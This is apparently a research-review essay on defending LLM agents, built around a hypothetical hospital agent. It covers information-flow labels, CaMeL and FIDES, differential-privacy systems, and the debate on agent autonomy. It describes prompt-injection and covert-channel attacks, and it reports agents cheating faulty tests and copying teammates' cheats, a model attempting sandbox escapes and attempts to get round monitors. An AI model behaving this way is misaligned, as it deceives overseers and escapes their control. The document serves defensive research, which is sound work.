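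In an ordinary program, it is fairly easy to see which inputs affect which outputs, but any word in a language model's context (all the text it is working from) may affect any word it writes. It is therefore safest to assume that everything the model writes carries the combined label of everything it has read. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied put trusted and untrusted text into one context. Under this assumption, a single outside message would make everything such an agent did afterwards untrusted.

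Software outside the model then checks the labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues give two general policies:

- **Trusted action.** The agent may do something with consequences only if no untrusted data influenced the call.
- **Permitted flow.** The agent may send data only if everyone who will receive it is a permitted reader.

If a stranger's message persuades the agent to mail Maria's record to the stranger, the call violates both policies. Under permitted flow alone, the message could not get the record to anyone who isn't allowed to read it, but it could still make the agent do other things. If only trusted action is enforced, users can send data to anyone, on the assumption that they mean to.

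Anthropic's two cases show why a hospital should apply both the trusted-action policy and the permitted-flow policy. In the Cowork case, the instructions came from an untrusted file, so the trusted-action policy could have blocked the upload. In the exercise, they came from an employee, whose requests count as trusted, so only the permitted-flow policy would have kept the keys from a stranger. Yet for tools that send data out, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires a call to satisfy only one of the two policies. Like most work in this field, it assumes that the user is trustworthy.

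### One request through CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems, CaMeL and FIDES, apply these ideas to agents. Suppose a receptionist types: "Read Maria's latest message. If she wants an appointment, book one and send a confirmation to the address she gives." An attacker has tampered with the message, adding an instruction to mail out all the patient records and giving the attacker's address as Maria's.

CaMeL comes from Google DeepMind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it builds on a design he proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two models. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

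1. **A privileged model plans the task.** It can call tools but sees only the receptionist's request. It writes a short program that reads the message, checks whether Maria wants an appointment and, if so, books one and confirms it.
2. **An interpreter runs the program.** It stores the message in a variable, which the privileged model never sees.
3. **A quarantined model reads the message.** It has no tools and can only return what the program asks for, which is a yes or no, a preferred date and an address. The attacker's text may corrupt these answers but can't add a step to the program.
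4. **The interpreter checks the labels.** It has recorded that the address came from an untrusted message. The policy for sending mail requires a trusted recipient, so it asks the receptionist to approve the address first.

Willison's original design lacked the last step, so an attacker could have redirected the confirmation by changing the address. If the receptionist had asked for the address on file, the check would have passed without a question.

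FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans, but plans one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the planner's context, FIDES hides that data in a variable. The planner might see when a message arrived but not its contents.

The planner has to learn something from the message to decide whether to book. It can question a quarantined model that is only allowed to answer yes or no, and then read the answer. FIDES records in the label that this answer is a single bit, so a policy can let one untrusted bit influence a booking but not untrusted free text. The planner may also read the whole message, but its context then becomes untrusted, and FIDES blocks any later step that requires a trusted context.

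Neither system can stop the attacker from changing that bit. A false "yes" would book an appointment Maria didn't want. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses between paths that the plan already contains but can't create a new one.

FIDES is better suited than CaMeL to tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads. CaMeL must plan for every possibility before it sees any data, which caused most of the failures on ordinary tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues observed. But FIDES consults its planner again at every step. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a version of CaMeL added 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent used, while a version of FIDES added 29.6 times as many.

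### Security gained and usefulness lost

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, plus a set of injection attacks. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed without attacks.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
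| Unprotected | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| The same agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

There were 152 successful attacks on the unprotected agent. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against any agent. Without them, 21 still succeeded against FIDES, because its planner could open hidden text and then act on it.

The checks and hidden variables together reduced completed tasks from about 84% to 50%, averaged over the four environments. Some of this loss was intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

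CaMeL shows a similar pattern. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, adapted CaMeL to run on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's creators, tested it on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These tests included no policies on where data could go, so a hospital that set some would probably see a larger drop in completed tasks.

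AgentDojo may also make defences look more practical than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences under attack on more open-ended tasks. The best completed 53.4% of the tasks, compared with about 80% on AgentDojo.

Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, think these comparisons are unfair because protected agents have to finish each task without help, while real unprotected agents ask a person before doing anything consequential. They therefore measured the share of tasks each agent could complete without any human approval. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential step completed 24.3%, and FIDES completed 50.1%. Their new agent, Prudentia, which has access to the labels and policies when it plans, completed 59.1%.

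Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains ten things to do, the user can approve the email once instead of each action separately. This could help because people stop paying attention to frequent requests, but it makes each approval riskier, since a user who vouches for a tampered email approves everything in it.

### Wrong labels

The guarantee depends on correct labels, and the tests made correct labels unusually easy to assign. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. No attack succeeded, which shows that the checks can stop these attacks when the labels are correct, but a hospital won't know in advance which fields an attacker will use.

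Even a reasonable label can mark data as trusted when an attacker can control it. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, which were labeled untrusted, but showed the amounts, which were labeled trusted. The agent saw a large amount and changed the password without reading any description. This broke no policy, even though anyone who can send the user a payment can choose the amount.

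The hospital can reduce such errors by labelling data by its source instead of judging its content. Everything that patients or other hospitals wrote would be untrusted, even if it is now stored in the hospital's own database. The labels also have to last from one session to the next, so *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line tool for agents, stores them with each file and prevents the agent's commands from changing them. It also lets users label network addresses, but if the hospital gave one label to a whole mail provider, it would repeat Anthropic's mistake of treating everything at an approved address alike.

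Labels can disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent included text from a database in its instructions to the next agent, which trusted all of the instructions and followed a command planted in that text. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of separately protected agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

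Their solution sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels attached. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and never with the new method. In the maintenance tasks, the method reduced the completion rate by a further 3.2 points. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, so the benchmark can't measure what the method adds for that model. In larger contests, attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model.

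The software that tracks labels can also have flaws. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge a finding that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes leaves a value marked as trusted even though the value depends on an untrusted condition. Correct rules give little protection if the interpreter misses a case, so the interpreter is part of the trusted computing base.

### Labels that spread until nothing is allowed

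Suppose the agent reads Maria's record and then Tom's in the same session. From then on, only reception may see anything the agent writes, so it can't mail Maria the time of her own appointment. Researchers call this label creep. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes the end point, where every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer serve a purpose.

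The simplest remedy is to start each request with an empty context, so that Tom's record can't affect Maria's letter. Dividing work between agents has a similar effect. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated thousands of tasks on different arrangements of agents, without using a language model. It counted the tool calls that produced sensitive data or came after an agent had received some.

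Fewer calls were affected when agents could pass data directly to each other, because every agent on an indirect route also picks up the label. Using more agents also helped, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them. But each connection needs monitoring, and if every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. Even in the best arrangement for each task, labels still spread to calls that might have been harmless. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs declassification, a controlled way to remove labels.

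Other proposals track more precisely what influenced a model's output. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected each tool call and drops the labels of the rest. With a small open model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels but wrongly dropped a label in 3.9% of runs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests soft labels that record how much information an output carries about each input. Such methods may make agents far more useful, but a system that is wrong in 3.9% of runs offers no guarantee against an attacker who can keep trying.

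Declassification keeps the guarantee only if the decision to remove a label is sound. For instance, a person could decide, or a fixed rule could specify, that an appointment time alone is safe to send to the patient. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because they think it depends too much on the situation, and they prefer to ask a person about each message.

### Policies nobody can write

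Someone has to write these rules and keep them up to date. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this limitation, along with the risk that users tire of approval requests. Willison welcomed the system as the first credible defence that doesn't just add more AI, but he is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues left data policies out of their experiments partly because choosing them would have been arbitrary.

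The best reply is that a few general policies may be enough. Kolluri and colleagues say that trusted action and permitted flow cover most practical cases, including the tasks in both of their benchmarks. The hospital's specialists could set these up once, so receptionists would never have to. The specialists would still need a list of permitted readers for each type of record, and a fixed list can't capture everything that contextual integrity requires.

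A hospital that can't manage this can use a cruder rule. In June 2025, Willison warned against giving one agent private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker needs untrusted content to carry the instructions, private data to steal, and external communication to get the data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft without anyone having to label anything.

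The hospital agent has all three, because it reads patient records, receives messages from strangers and sends mail. The hospital could divide it in two. A statistics agent would read the records but show its answers only on staff screens. A booking agent would read messages and send mail but see only the calendar and contact details. This would greatly reduce what an attacker could steal with a single message, although some private information would still be exposed, such as an appointment at the kidney clinic. The rule also covers only theft. An attacker who wants to cancel appointments needs neither the records nor the mail account.

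### Is it the best single addition?

Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to anyone who can add only one advanced mechanism. Of the nine kinds of protection they compared, only this one addressed both of the least-protected risks. The first is that harmless pieces of information may add up to something private over several steps, and the second is that an observer may infer something the agent never stated.

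Their comparison is based on the literature, not on measurements. They rate information-flow control as "emerging" and access control, which they treat as the primary protection, as "mature". They also assume an honest-but-curious adversary, who follows the rules while trying to learn more than they should. Costa and colleagues provide stronger evidence on this point because they tested FIDES against openly malicious text. But their benchmark, AgentDojo, measures resistance to injected instructions, so their results do little to support the claim about inference and accumulation.

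FIDES also doesn't prevent an observer from inferring private information from the agent's choices. Its guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers only data that the agent copies or transforms and sends. If the agent contacts the kidney clinic after reading Maria's record, an observer who sees the clinic's name learns something about her even if the message is empty. Costa and colleagues also exclude timing and other side channels. They considered a stricter guarantee but rejected it because it would let the agent do hardly anything publicly visible after reading something private. *SPA* (2026) covers part of the gap by checking the whole plan before it runs. If private data determines whether a step happens, that step gets the private label too.

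Statistics are even harder to control with labels, because a label shows that a statistic came from patient records but not how much it reveals about any one of them. A count of epilepsy patients computed from all 10,000 of a hospital's records carries all their labels, so almost nobody outside the hospital may see it. If the hospital removes the labels, anyone may see the count, including someone who will combine it with a dozen others.

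The recommendation is therefore sound for the half of the hospital agent that reads strangers' messages and sends mail, once the hospital has a working sandbox and has limited what the agent can read. Nothing else described so far can stop a stranger's message from making the agent send Maria's record through an approved mail service while still letting the agent write to her doctor. For the half that answers statistical questions, the recommended measure can only block all the answers or allow them all.

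## Can the two tools be combined, and what would still be uncovered?

Differential privacy can supply the rule that labels lack for releasing statistics such as the epilepsy count. If a program has added enough noise and the privacy budget allows it, the hospital can remove the patients' labels and publish the result. Roy, Setty and colleagues (2010) built this idea into *Airavat*, a system that gives every result the labels of all its inputs and removes a data owner's label only if the owner agreed in advance and the computation was differentially private.

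### Why each tool needs the other

A privacy budget limits what an agent can learn only if the agent has no way to reach the data except through the component that tracks the budget. Suppose a hospital gives its agent a query service with a total budget of ε = 1 but leaves an old database password in a file the agent can read. The agent can get noisy answers to ten queries, then use the password to copy the exact table. The service will still report a total of ε = 1 because it counts only its own answers. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) describes another way a second route can open, when the agent connects through a shared account that has wider access than the person asking the question.

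A sandbox can close these other routes, but it doesn't limit what a permitted answer reveals. Suppose the agent's program has no network or file access, and its only job is to return the number of missed diabetes checks. An attacker who controls the program can make it return a million if Maria has epilepsy and zero if she doesn't. The sandbox lets the number out because the program is supposed to return a number. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) makes the same point about agents that query databases. Isolating the code they write prevents many attacks, but information can still leak through the analysis and its charts.

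### Airavat

Airavat runs on MapReduce, a way of dividing a large computation among many machines. A program called a mapper processes each record separately, and a reducer combines the results. Anyone may write the mapper, but the reducer must come from a small trusted set, such as sum and count. If the hospital agent wrote a mapper to total last year's clinic visits, Airavat would handle it like this:

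1. The agent declares that each patient contributes a value between 0 and 10.
2. Airavat subtracts the cost from the privacy budget before the mapper runs.
3. The mapper runs in a sandbox with no network access and almost no access to files.
4. A checker replaces any value outside the declared range with one inside it. If the mapper returns a million for Maria, the checker changes it to 5.
5. The trusted reducer adds up the values and adds Laplace noise with a scale of 10/ε.

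A malicious mapper therefore spoils its own answer without exposing Maria. Airavat doesn't report when it replaces a value, because that would reveal something about her. In tests, programs took at most about a third longer than on an unprotected system.

The method works only for numbers whose names the analyst supplies in advance. The agent could ask how many patients take a particular drug, but not for a list of all drugs with their counts, because a malicious mapper could hide a patient's details in an invented drug name. This restriction rules out most of what a language model writes. Once the privacy budget runs out, Airavat still runs programs but leaves the labels on their results.

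### Sample and aggregate

Mohan, Thakurta and colleagues (2012), in *GUPT*, removed the need to write programs in a special form. GUPT uses a method called sample and aggregate, which runs the same program on many small parts of the data and averages the outputs. Suppose the agent has written a program that estimates the percentage of diabetic patients whose treatment is working:

1. GUPT randomly divides the 10,000 patient records into 100 blocks of 100.
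2. It runs the program on each block in a separate sandbox.
3. It clamps each output to the range 0 to 100, so that −20 becomes 0 and 5,000 becomes 100.
4. It averages the 100 outputs.
5. It adds Laplace noise and returns the result.

Maria's record is in only one block. Whatever the program does, changing her record can move that block's output by at most 100, and so the average by at most 100/100 = 1. With ε = 1, the noise must have a scale of 1/1 = 1, which keeps it within 3 percentage points of zero in 95% of draws. Nobody has to read or understand the program, so the method is well suited to code written by an agent.

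This calculation depends on the isolation between blocks. Suppose the program could leave a mark in a shared file when it found Maria's record, and every other run returned 100 instead of 0 if it found the mark. Her record could then move the average by up to 100. Noise with a scale of 1 would give an ε of 100, although the account would still show 1. GUPT therefore prevents the runs from communicating and empties each one's working folder afterwards. In one test, this isolation added only 1.26% to the running time.

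The larger drawback is lower accuracy. More blocks mean less noise, but each run has less data. The standard number of blocks is *n*^0.4, so 10,000 records would be split into about 40 blocks of about 250 records each, and the noise would have a scale of about 2.5. Mohan and colleagues tested a program that predicts which chemical compounds cause cancer, using 26,733 compounds. The program was right 94% of the time when it ran on all the data, 82% on a single block without noise, and between 75% and 80% under GUPT. Most of the loss therefore came from the small blocks.

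A hospital would notice this most with rare conditions. If 120 of its 10,000 patients have epilepsy, about 30 of the 100 blocks will contain none of them, and a program that estimates their average age will have no ages to average in those blocks.

### Leaks that bypass the noise

A program can also reveal a record without putting anything in its answer. Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan (2011), in *Differential Privacy Under Fire*, considered an attacker who submits programs over a network and sees the answer, the time it arrives and whether the system refuses to give one. They demonstrated three attacks on PINQ, an earlier system for private queries:

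- **Timing.** The program always returns zero, but pauses for several seconds if it finds a certain record.
- **Shared state.** The program sets a variable when it finds the record, and then changes its output for every record that follows.
- **Budget.** The program runs an extra query when it finds the record, and the attacker sees the remaining budget fall.

Airavat resisted the budget attack because it deducts from the privacy budget before running a query, but its published version was open to timing attacks. Its defence against shared state also created a new leak. If a mapper tried to use a forbidden variable, Airavat marked the whole result as not differentially private, and the attacker could see the mark.

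Roy and colleagues knew about the timing channel but argued that it was too slow to be an attractive way to steal data. For example, a mapper that never finishes reveals one bit per run. Haeberlen and colleagues replied that one bit is too many if it reveals the answer to an embarrassing question about a named person. Differential privacy's guarantee applies to each person, so a reliable signal about Maria's epilepsy violates it whatever ε the hospital chose. Haeberlen and colleagues accepted that Airavat might be good enough for analysts who are careless but not malicious. That assumption doesn't suit an agent that reads strangers' messages, because an attacker may have written its instructions.

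The Fuzz system gives a program a fixed time to process each record. If the program finishes early, Fuzz waits. If it runs over, Fuzz stops it and substitutes a default value, which doesn't increase the sensitivity because it lies within the permitted range. Fuzz also works out how much of the privacy budget the program will use by analysing its code before it sees any data. GUPT later used similar defences, with a fixed running time for each block and a budget that the program cannot affect. Fixed running times slow the work down, since even a quick program has to take its full allotted time.

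An agent could also signal through the number of queries it sends. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* fixes that number in advance and pads the record of calls with meaningless symbols so that its length reveals nothing.

All of this assumes that the attacker is at the other end of a network. Haeberlen and colleagues consider covert channels essentially impossible to eliminate if the attacker can run other programs on the same machine and measure things such as its processor and disk use. The hospital agent runs its own code, so the query service should be on a different machine from the agent's sandbox.

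### Versions with language models

Google has used a similar design with a language model in place of the mapper. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that studies how people use AI features on their phones. Each phone encrypts its data and uploads it to a server, where special hardware keeps the decrypted data hidden even from the company that runs the server. A small Gemma model reads one upload and summarises it, for example by naming the topic of a voice recording. The software resets the model completely before the next upload. A separate program counts the topics, adds noise and releases the totals.

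The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the model's behaviour or its prompt. An instruction injected into an upload can affect only that upload's contribution, which the counting program limits. The service that holds the decryption keys also records how often the system has used the data, and wiping this record would also destroy the keys.

The clamping limits need protection as well. When analysts don't know suitable limits, Google's system makes a noisy estimate of them from part of the data. Cheu and colleagues show what could happen without the noise. Suppose the system set a limit at the 83rd percentile, and an attacker mixed Alice's upload with 82 fake ones that count towards one topic and 17 that count towards two. The limit would then equal the number of topics in Alice's upload, and could reveal whether she had an embarrassing one.

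The guarantee covers each upload, not each person, and the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through timing, memory access or the length of encrypted data. The model also isn't an agent, because it never chooses what to do next.

*A Data-Isolated Agent Harness for Analytical Workflows* (Dahl, 2026) gives the model more freedom but keeps it away from the data. The model develops an analysis by trying tools on an empty copy of the database. Ordinary software then saves the steps that produced the chosen result and runs them on the real records without any model. In a demonstration on Dahl's own chess games, the model made 14 tool calls and the software kept the 10 needed for the result. An instruction hidden in a patient's notes would have no effect in such a system, because no model would read the notes.

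Dahl's system adds no noise, so it can return exact small counts, such as the four losses in one group of chess games. A user might also reveal private results to the model by asking a follow-up question. Some mistakes don't show up on an empty database, such as a query that counts the same patient several times.

The two approaches would combine well. The hospital agent could write its program against an empty database, and a service like GUPT could run the program on isolated blocks of real records and return a noisy answer. Neither Dahl nor Mohan and colleagues tested this combination. It would give a strong guarantee for statistics, with the loss of accuracy that GUPT showed, but statistics are only part of the agent's work.

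### The hospital agent's tasks

The table assumes the hospital has a working sandbox, a private query service as the only route to statistics, and label checks on outgoing data.

| Task | Which guarantee applies | What is left open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a statistical question | Differential privacy limits what the answer reveals about each patient, and the sandbox blocks other routes to the records | Timing and other side channels, and harmful facts about whole groups |
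| Book one patient's appointment | The sandbox limits the agent to the calendar and mail tools, and the label check limits who receives the details | A wrong or unwanted booking |
| Mail a summary to a doctor | Egress control allows only the mail service, and the label check allows only permitted readers | Errors in the summary, and whether the doctor needs it |
| Delete a record | The sandbox prevents it if the agent has no permission to delete | Everything, if the agent has permission |
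| Keep a note in memory | Differential privacy covers a note made only from noisy answers, and labels can restrict other notes if they last between sessions | Private details without labels, and false or planted notes |
| Send a message to another agent | The sandbox limits which agents it can contact, and differential privacy covers noisy figures | Private text, lost labels and bad examples |

Differential privacy usefully protects the first task and parts of the last two. The sandbox applies to all six, but it limits only what the agent can reach.

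### Harmful actions and false data

Suppose staff ask the agent to remove duplicate records and give it permission to delete. Syed and colleagues list a failure in which an agent deletes active files because their names match the word "old". The hospital agent could similarly mistake two patients with the same name for one and delete a record that a doctor still needs. The sandbox would allow the deletion, and the hospital's statistics probably wouldn't reveal it either, because the noise that hides Maria's record would also hide its disappearance. The hospital would do better to let the agent only mark records for deletion, and to delete them after a person has approved it or a waiting period has passed.

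Neither tool checks whether the data is true. Clamping also gives statistics some protection against false data. In the example with 100 blocks, one false record can move the average by at most 1, although 50 false records could move it by as much as 50. No such limit applies to one patient's care. If someone removes a penicillin allergy from Maria's record, the agent may read a permitted file and mail the right doctor a dangerous summary.

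The agent can also falsify a correct answer. If the query service returns 127 and the agent reports 1,270, the differential privacy guarantee still holds, because the agent has only further processed a noisy answer. *Data Agents Under Attack* warns that false data can also leave other users without service, because a few skewed values in a column that links two tables can make a query use many times more computing resources.

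### Memory between sessions

Airavat, GUPT and Google's system all prevent information from carrying over, so that one person's data affects only one contribution. Airavat stops a mapper from keeping anything from one record to the next, GUPT empties the working folder, and Google's software resets the model after each upload. An assistant that remembers its users does carry information over. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) names composition and budgeting as difficulties in moving differential privacy from batch analysis to long agent sessions.

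Suppose the agent records that Maria has epilepsy and prefers morning appointments. A week later Tom asks why he can't have an early slot, and the agent explains that it keeps one for a patient with epilepsy. The sandbox lets the agent read its own notes, and the privacy budget didn't cover this one because it came from a booking. A label could have prevented the reply, but only if the agent's software had stored the label with the note and checked it before answering Tom.

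The hospital could instead give the agent a separate memory for each patient and open only the one for the current request. This would keep Maria's note out of Tom's session. It wouldn't help if the note was false, or if an attacker had planted an instruction in the agent's memory for Maria, which the agent would read every time she wrote.

### Agents that are each confined but harmful together

Dividing work between agents can undo the limits on each one. If the hospital splits its agent into a statistics agent and a booking agent but lets the first write freely to the second, the statistics agent can pass records to the booking agent, which can mail them out, even though each stays within its own sandbox. The hospital has to treat the channel between them as a way for data to leave.

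One option is to allow only certain kinds of content through that channel. In *Typed Federated Artifacts for the Agentic Web* (2026), agents at different organisations share what they have learned about using tools. The system clamps the numbers they share, such as success rates, and adds noise, for a total privacy loss of *R*ε after *R* rounds. It also masks private details in the text they share, but the paper claims no formal privacy guarantee for that text. The hospital's agents could safely exchange noisy counts this way, but not summaries of patients' notes.

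Agents can also lead each other into bad behaviour without passing on any private data. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents based on six leading commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

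In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of earlier work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though the record nearly always labelled it as rejected.

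Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. When honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A sandbox around each agent would not have prevented this, because the agents used only a record they had permission to read. Differential privacy wouldn't apply either, since the record contained no personal data. In a hospital, one agent might mark follow-up calls as complete to satisfy an automatic check, and others might copy it. The hospital example is a guess, because every task in the experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

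Behaviour didn't always carry over to new work. When Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat broke the rule, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Starting each task with a fresh context may therefore help.

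Results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings. But once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

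These results suggest that the hospital should hold back each agent's work until a check is complete and keep rejected work out of the shared record, which a sandbox can enforce. This might not be enough, because agents also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail. Of the agents that saw six teammates fail and had no cheat to copy, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

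## What do researchers say must improve before agents get more autonomy?

Mitchell thinks developers are giving agents autonomy faster than anyone is improving the tools to constrain them. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), and later in a May 2025 interview with the Institute for Security and Technology, she argues that risk grows as people hand over control, that nobody can predict what an agent will do with that control, and that security has not kept pace.

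### Mitchell's premises

Mitchell and colleagues give a technical reason why risk should grow as agents gain more control. At the four lower levels of their scale, developers write all the code the agent can run, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes new code can cause breaches its developers never foresaw. This argument is convincing for limits built into the agent's own software but less so for limits outside it, because a network filter on another machine applies the same rules to the hospital agent's new program as to any other.

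The paper accepts that some benefits also grow with autonomy, such as help that needs less guidance, but it finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. To support keeping people in control, it cites a false alarm from 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. Those people could check a second source of information, which a receptionist approving an agent's request often can't do.

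Mitchell traces the unpredictability of agents to their models. Developers don't have a good grasp of what is in the training data, and the models can produce code that nobody designed. To make an agent safe, she told the Institute, people would have to anticipate every solution it might find. She sees a conflict between this requirement and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, which aims for solutions that people haven't thought of.

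A sandbox partly avoids this problem, because its designers only need to foresee what an agent could do with the access they grant. Even that can be hard, as Anthropic found when files left the sandbox through the company's own approved service.

Mitchell said sandbox products such as Docker and E2B were the state of the art in 2025 but were not bulletproof. Both defences and models have improved since then. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that by September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour, including sandbox escapes and attempts to get round monitors.

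Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a sandbox in 1.5% of runs, but only in experiments where it couldn't complete the task any other way. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a low rate produces many incidents. The total is therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would misbehave.

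Mitchell told the Institute that companies will probably deploy fully autonomous agents despite her argument, and that a company that moves slowly can lose its users to a competitor. She therefore wants developers to work on safeguards at the same time. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) also calls full autonomy premature and criticises treating an agent's independence as the main measure of progress.

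### What Mitchell wants built

Most agents use general-purpose models, which can write essays and recipes as well as code. Mitchell would prefer models trained for particular tasks on carefully chosen data, because an agent can't do something unexpected in a field its model's training didn't cover. A general model might be able to attack a network, while a scheduling model trained this way might not. The scheduling model could still cancel the wrong appointment, since its job requires the ability to cancel appointments, and it might struggle with patients' messages, which can be about anything.

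Mitchell also wants research into certifying security and into "AI agent arenas", where agents could interact across a few applications but do nothing outside them. Separate limits on each agent may not be enough. In her example, an agent that controls traffic lights to slow cars near children or wildlife could delay people escaping a wildfire. An arena would limit what the agents could reach, but someone would still have to decide which goal comes first. She suggests that a manager agent with a view of the whole system might help.

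In her most ambitious request, she said that differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee and that "we need to have something like that for safety as well." A similar definition for safety could require that the probability of a harmful action in one task be at most δ, whatever an attacker writes. These bounds would add up across tasks, much as privacy losses do. If δ were one in 100,000, the chance of any harmful action in 1,000 tasks would be at most 1%.

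Nobody can yet prove such a bound for a language model. In differential privacy, programmers choose the noise, so they know its probabilities exactly, but they don't know the probability that a model will follow an untested instruction. Harm is also harder to define than privacy loss. For example, whether cancelling an appointment is harmful depends on whether the user wanted to keep it.

A fixed rule outside the model can reduce δ to zero for actions that software can recognise, such as contacting an unlisted address. Similarly, the 2025 paper calls for ways to verify that agents stay within intended limits and can't override constraints people have set. This is more realistic than a general guarantee of safety because people can write down the limits in advance.

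### Anthropic's case for containment

Anthropic takes a more favourable view of autonomy in *How we contain Claude across products*. A year earlier, it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. By 2026, such access was routine, and the company says this has made its developers more productive.

Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and calls the second part the blast radius. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but wider access has increased the damage they could do. Suppose the hospital agent fails in one session in 1,000 and each failure exposes 10 records. On average, it exposes 0.01 records per session. If the failure rate falls to one in 10,000 but wider access means each failure exposes all 10,000 records, the average rises to one record per session, a hundred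 times as many.

Anthropic uses sandboxes, virtual machines and egress control to limit the damage an agent can do. With a firm boundary, people can supervise agents less closely, and the company provides a container in which Claude Code can run unattended. It also argues that the loss from not deploying agents is growing, because they can now do work that once took a person or a whole team. It gives no figures for this loss, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it sells agents. But in April 2026 it held back Claude Mythos Preview because the model could have done too much damage.

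### Approval fatigue

Anthropic observed that users paid less attention to permission requests as the number of requests increased. It also found that users approved 93% of requests, but this is weaker evidence of inattention because most of those requests may have deserved approval.

Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. They may therefore be supervising it differently, by stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic expects this kind of supervision to become less reliable as agents write more ambitious commands and work in groups.

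Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents can make people worse at supervising them. They draw on the "irony of automation", which Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails.

A person who approves an agent's actions has to follow its plan, judge each step as an expert would and foresee the consequences, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. People respond by taking shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Poor supervision may also affect future models, because developers often train them on human feedback.

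Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from chatbots, so it is less clear how quickly people who supervise agents lose their skills. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses and displays that help supervisors keep track of what an agent is doing. They want employers to rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue, and make sure they keep using their own skills. A hospital that uses an agent to book appointments could have receptionists book some themselves, and have the agent ask for their approval only when an action is hard to undo.

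### Where the two positions differ

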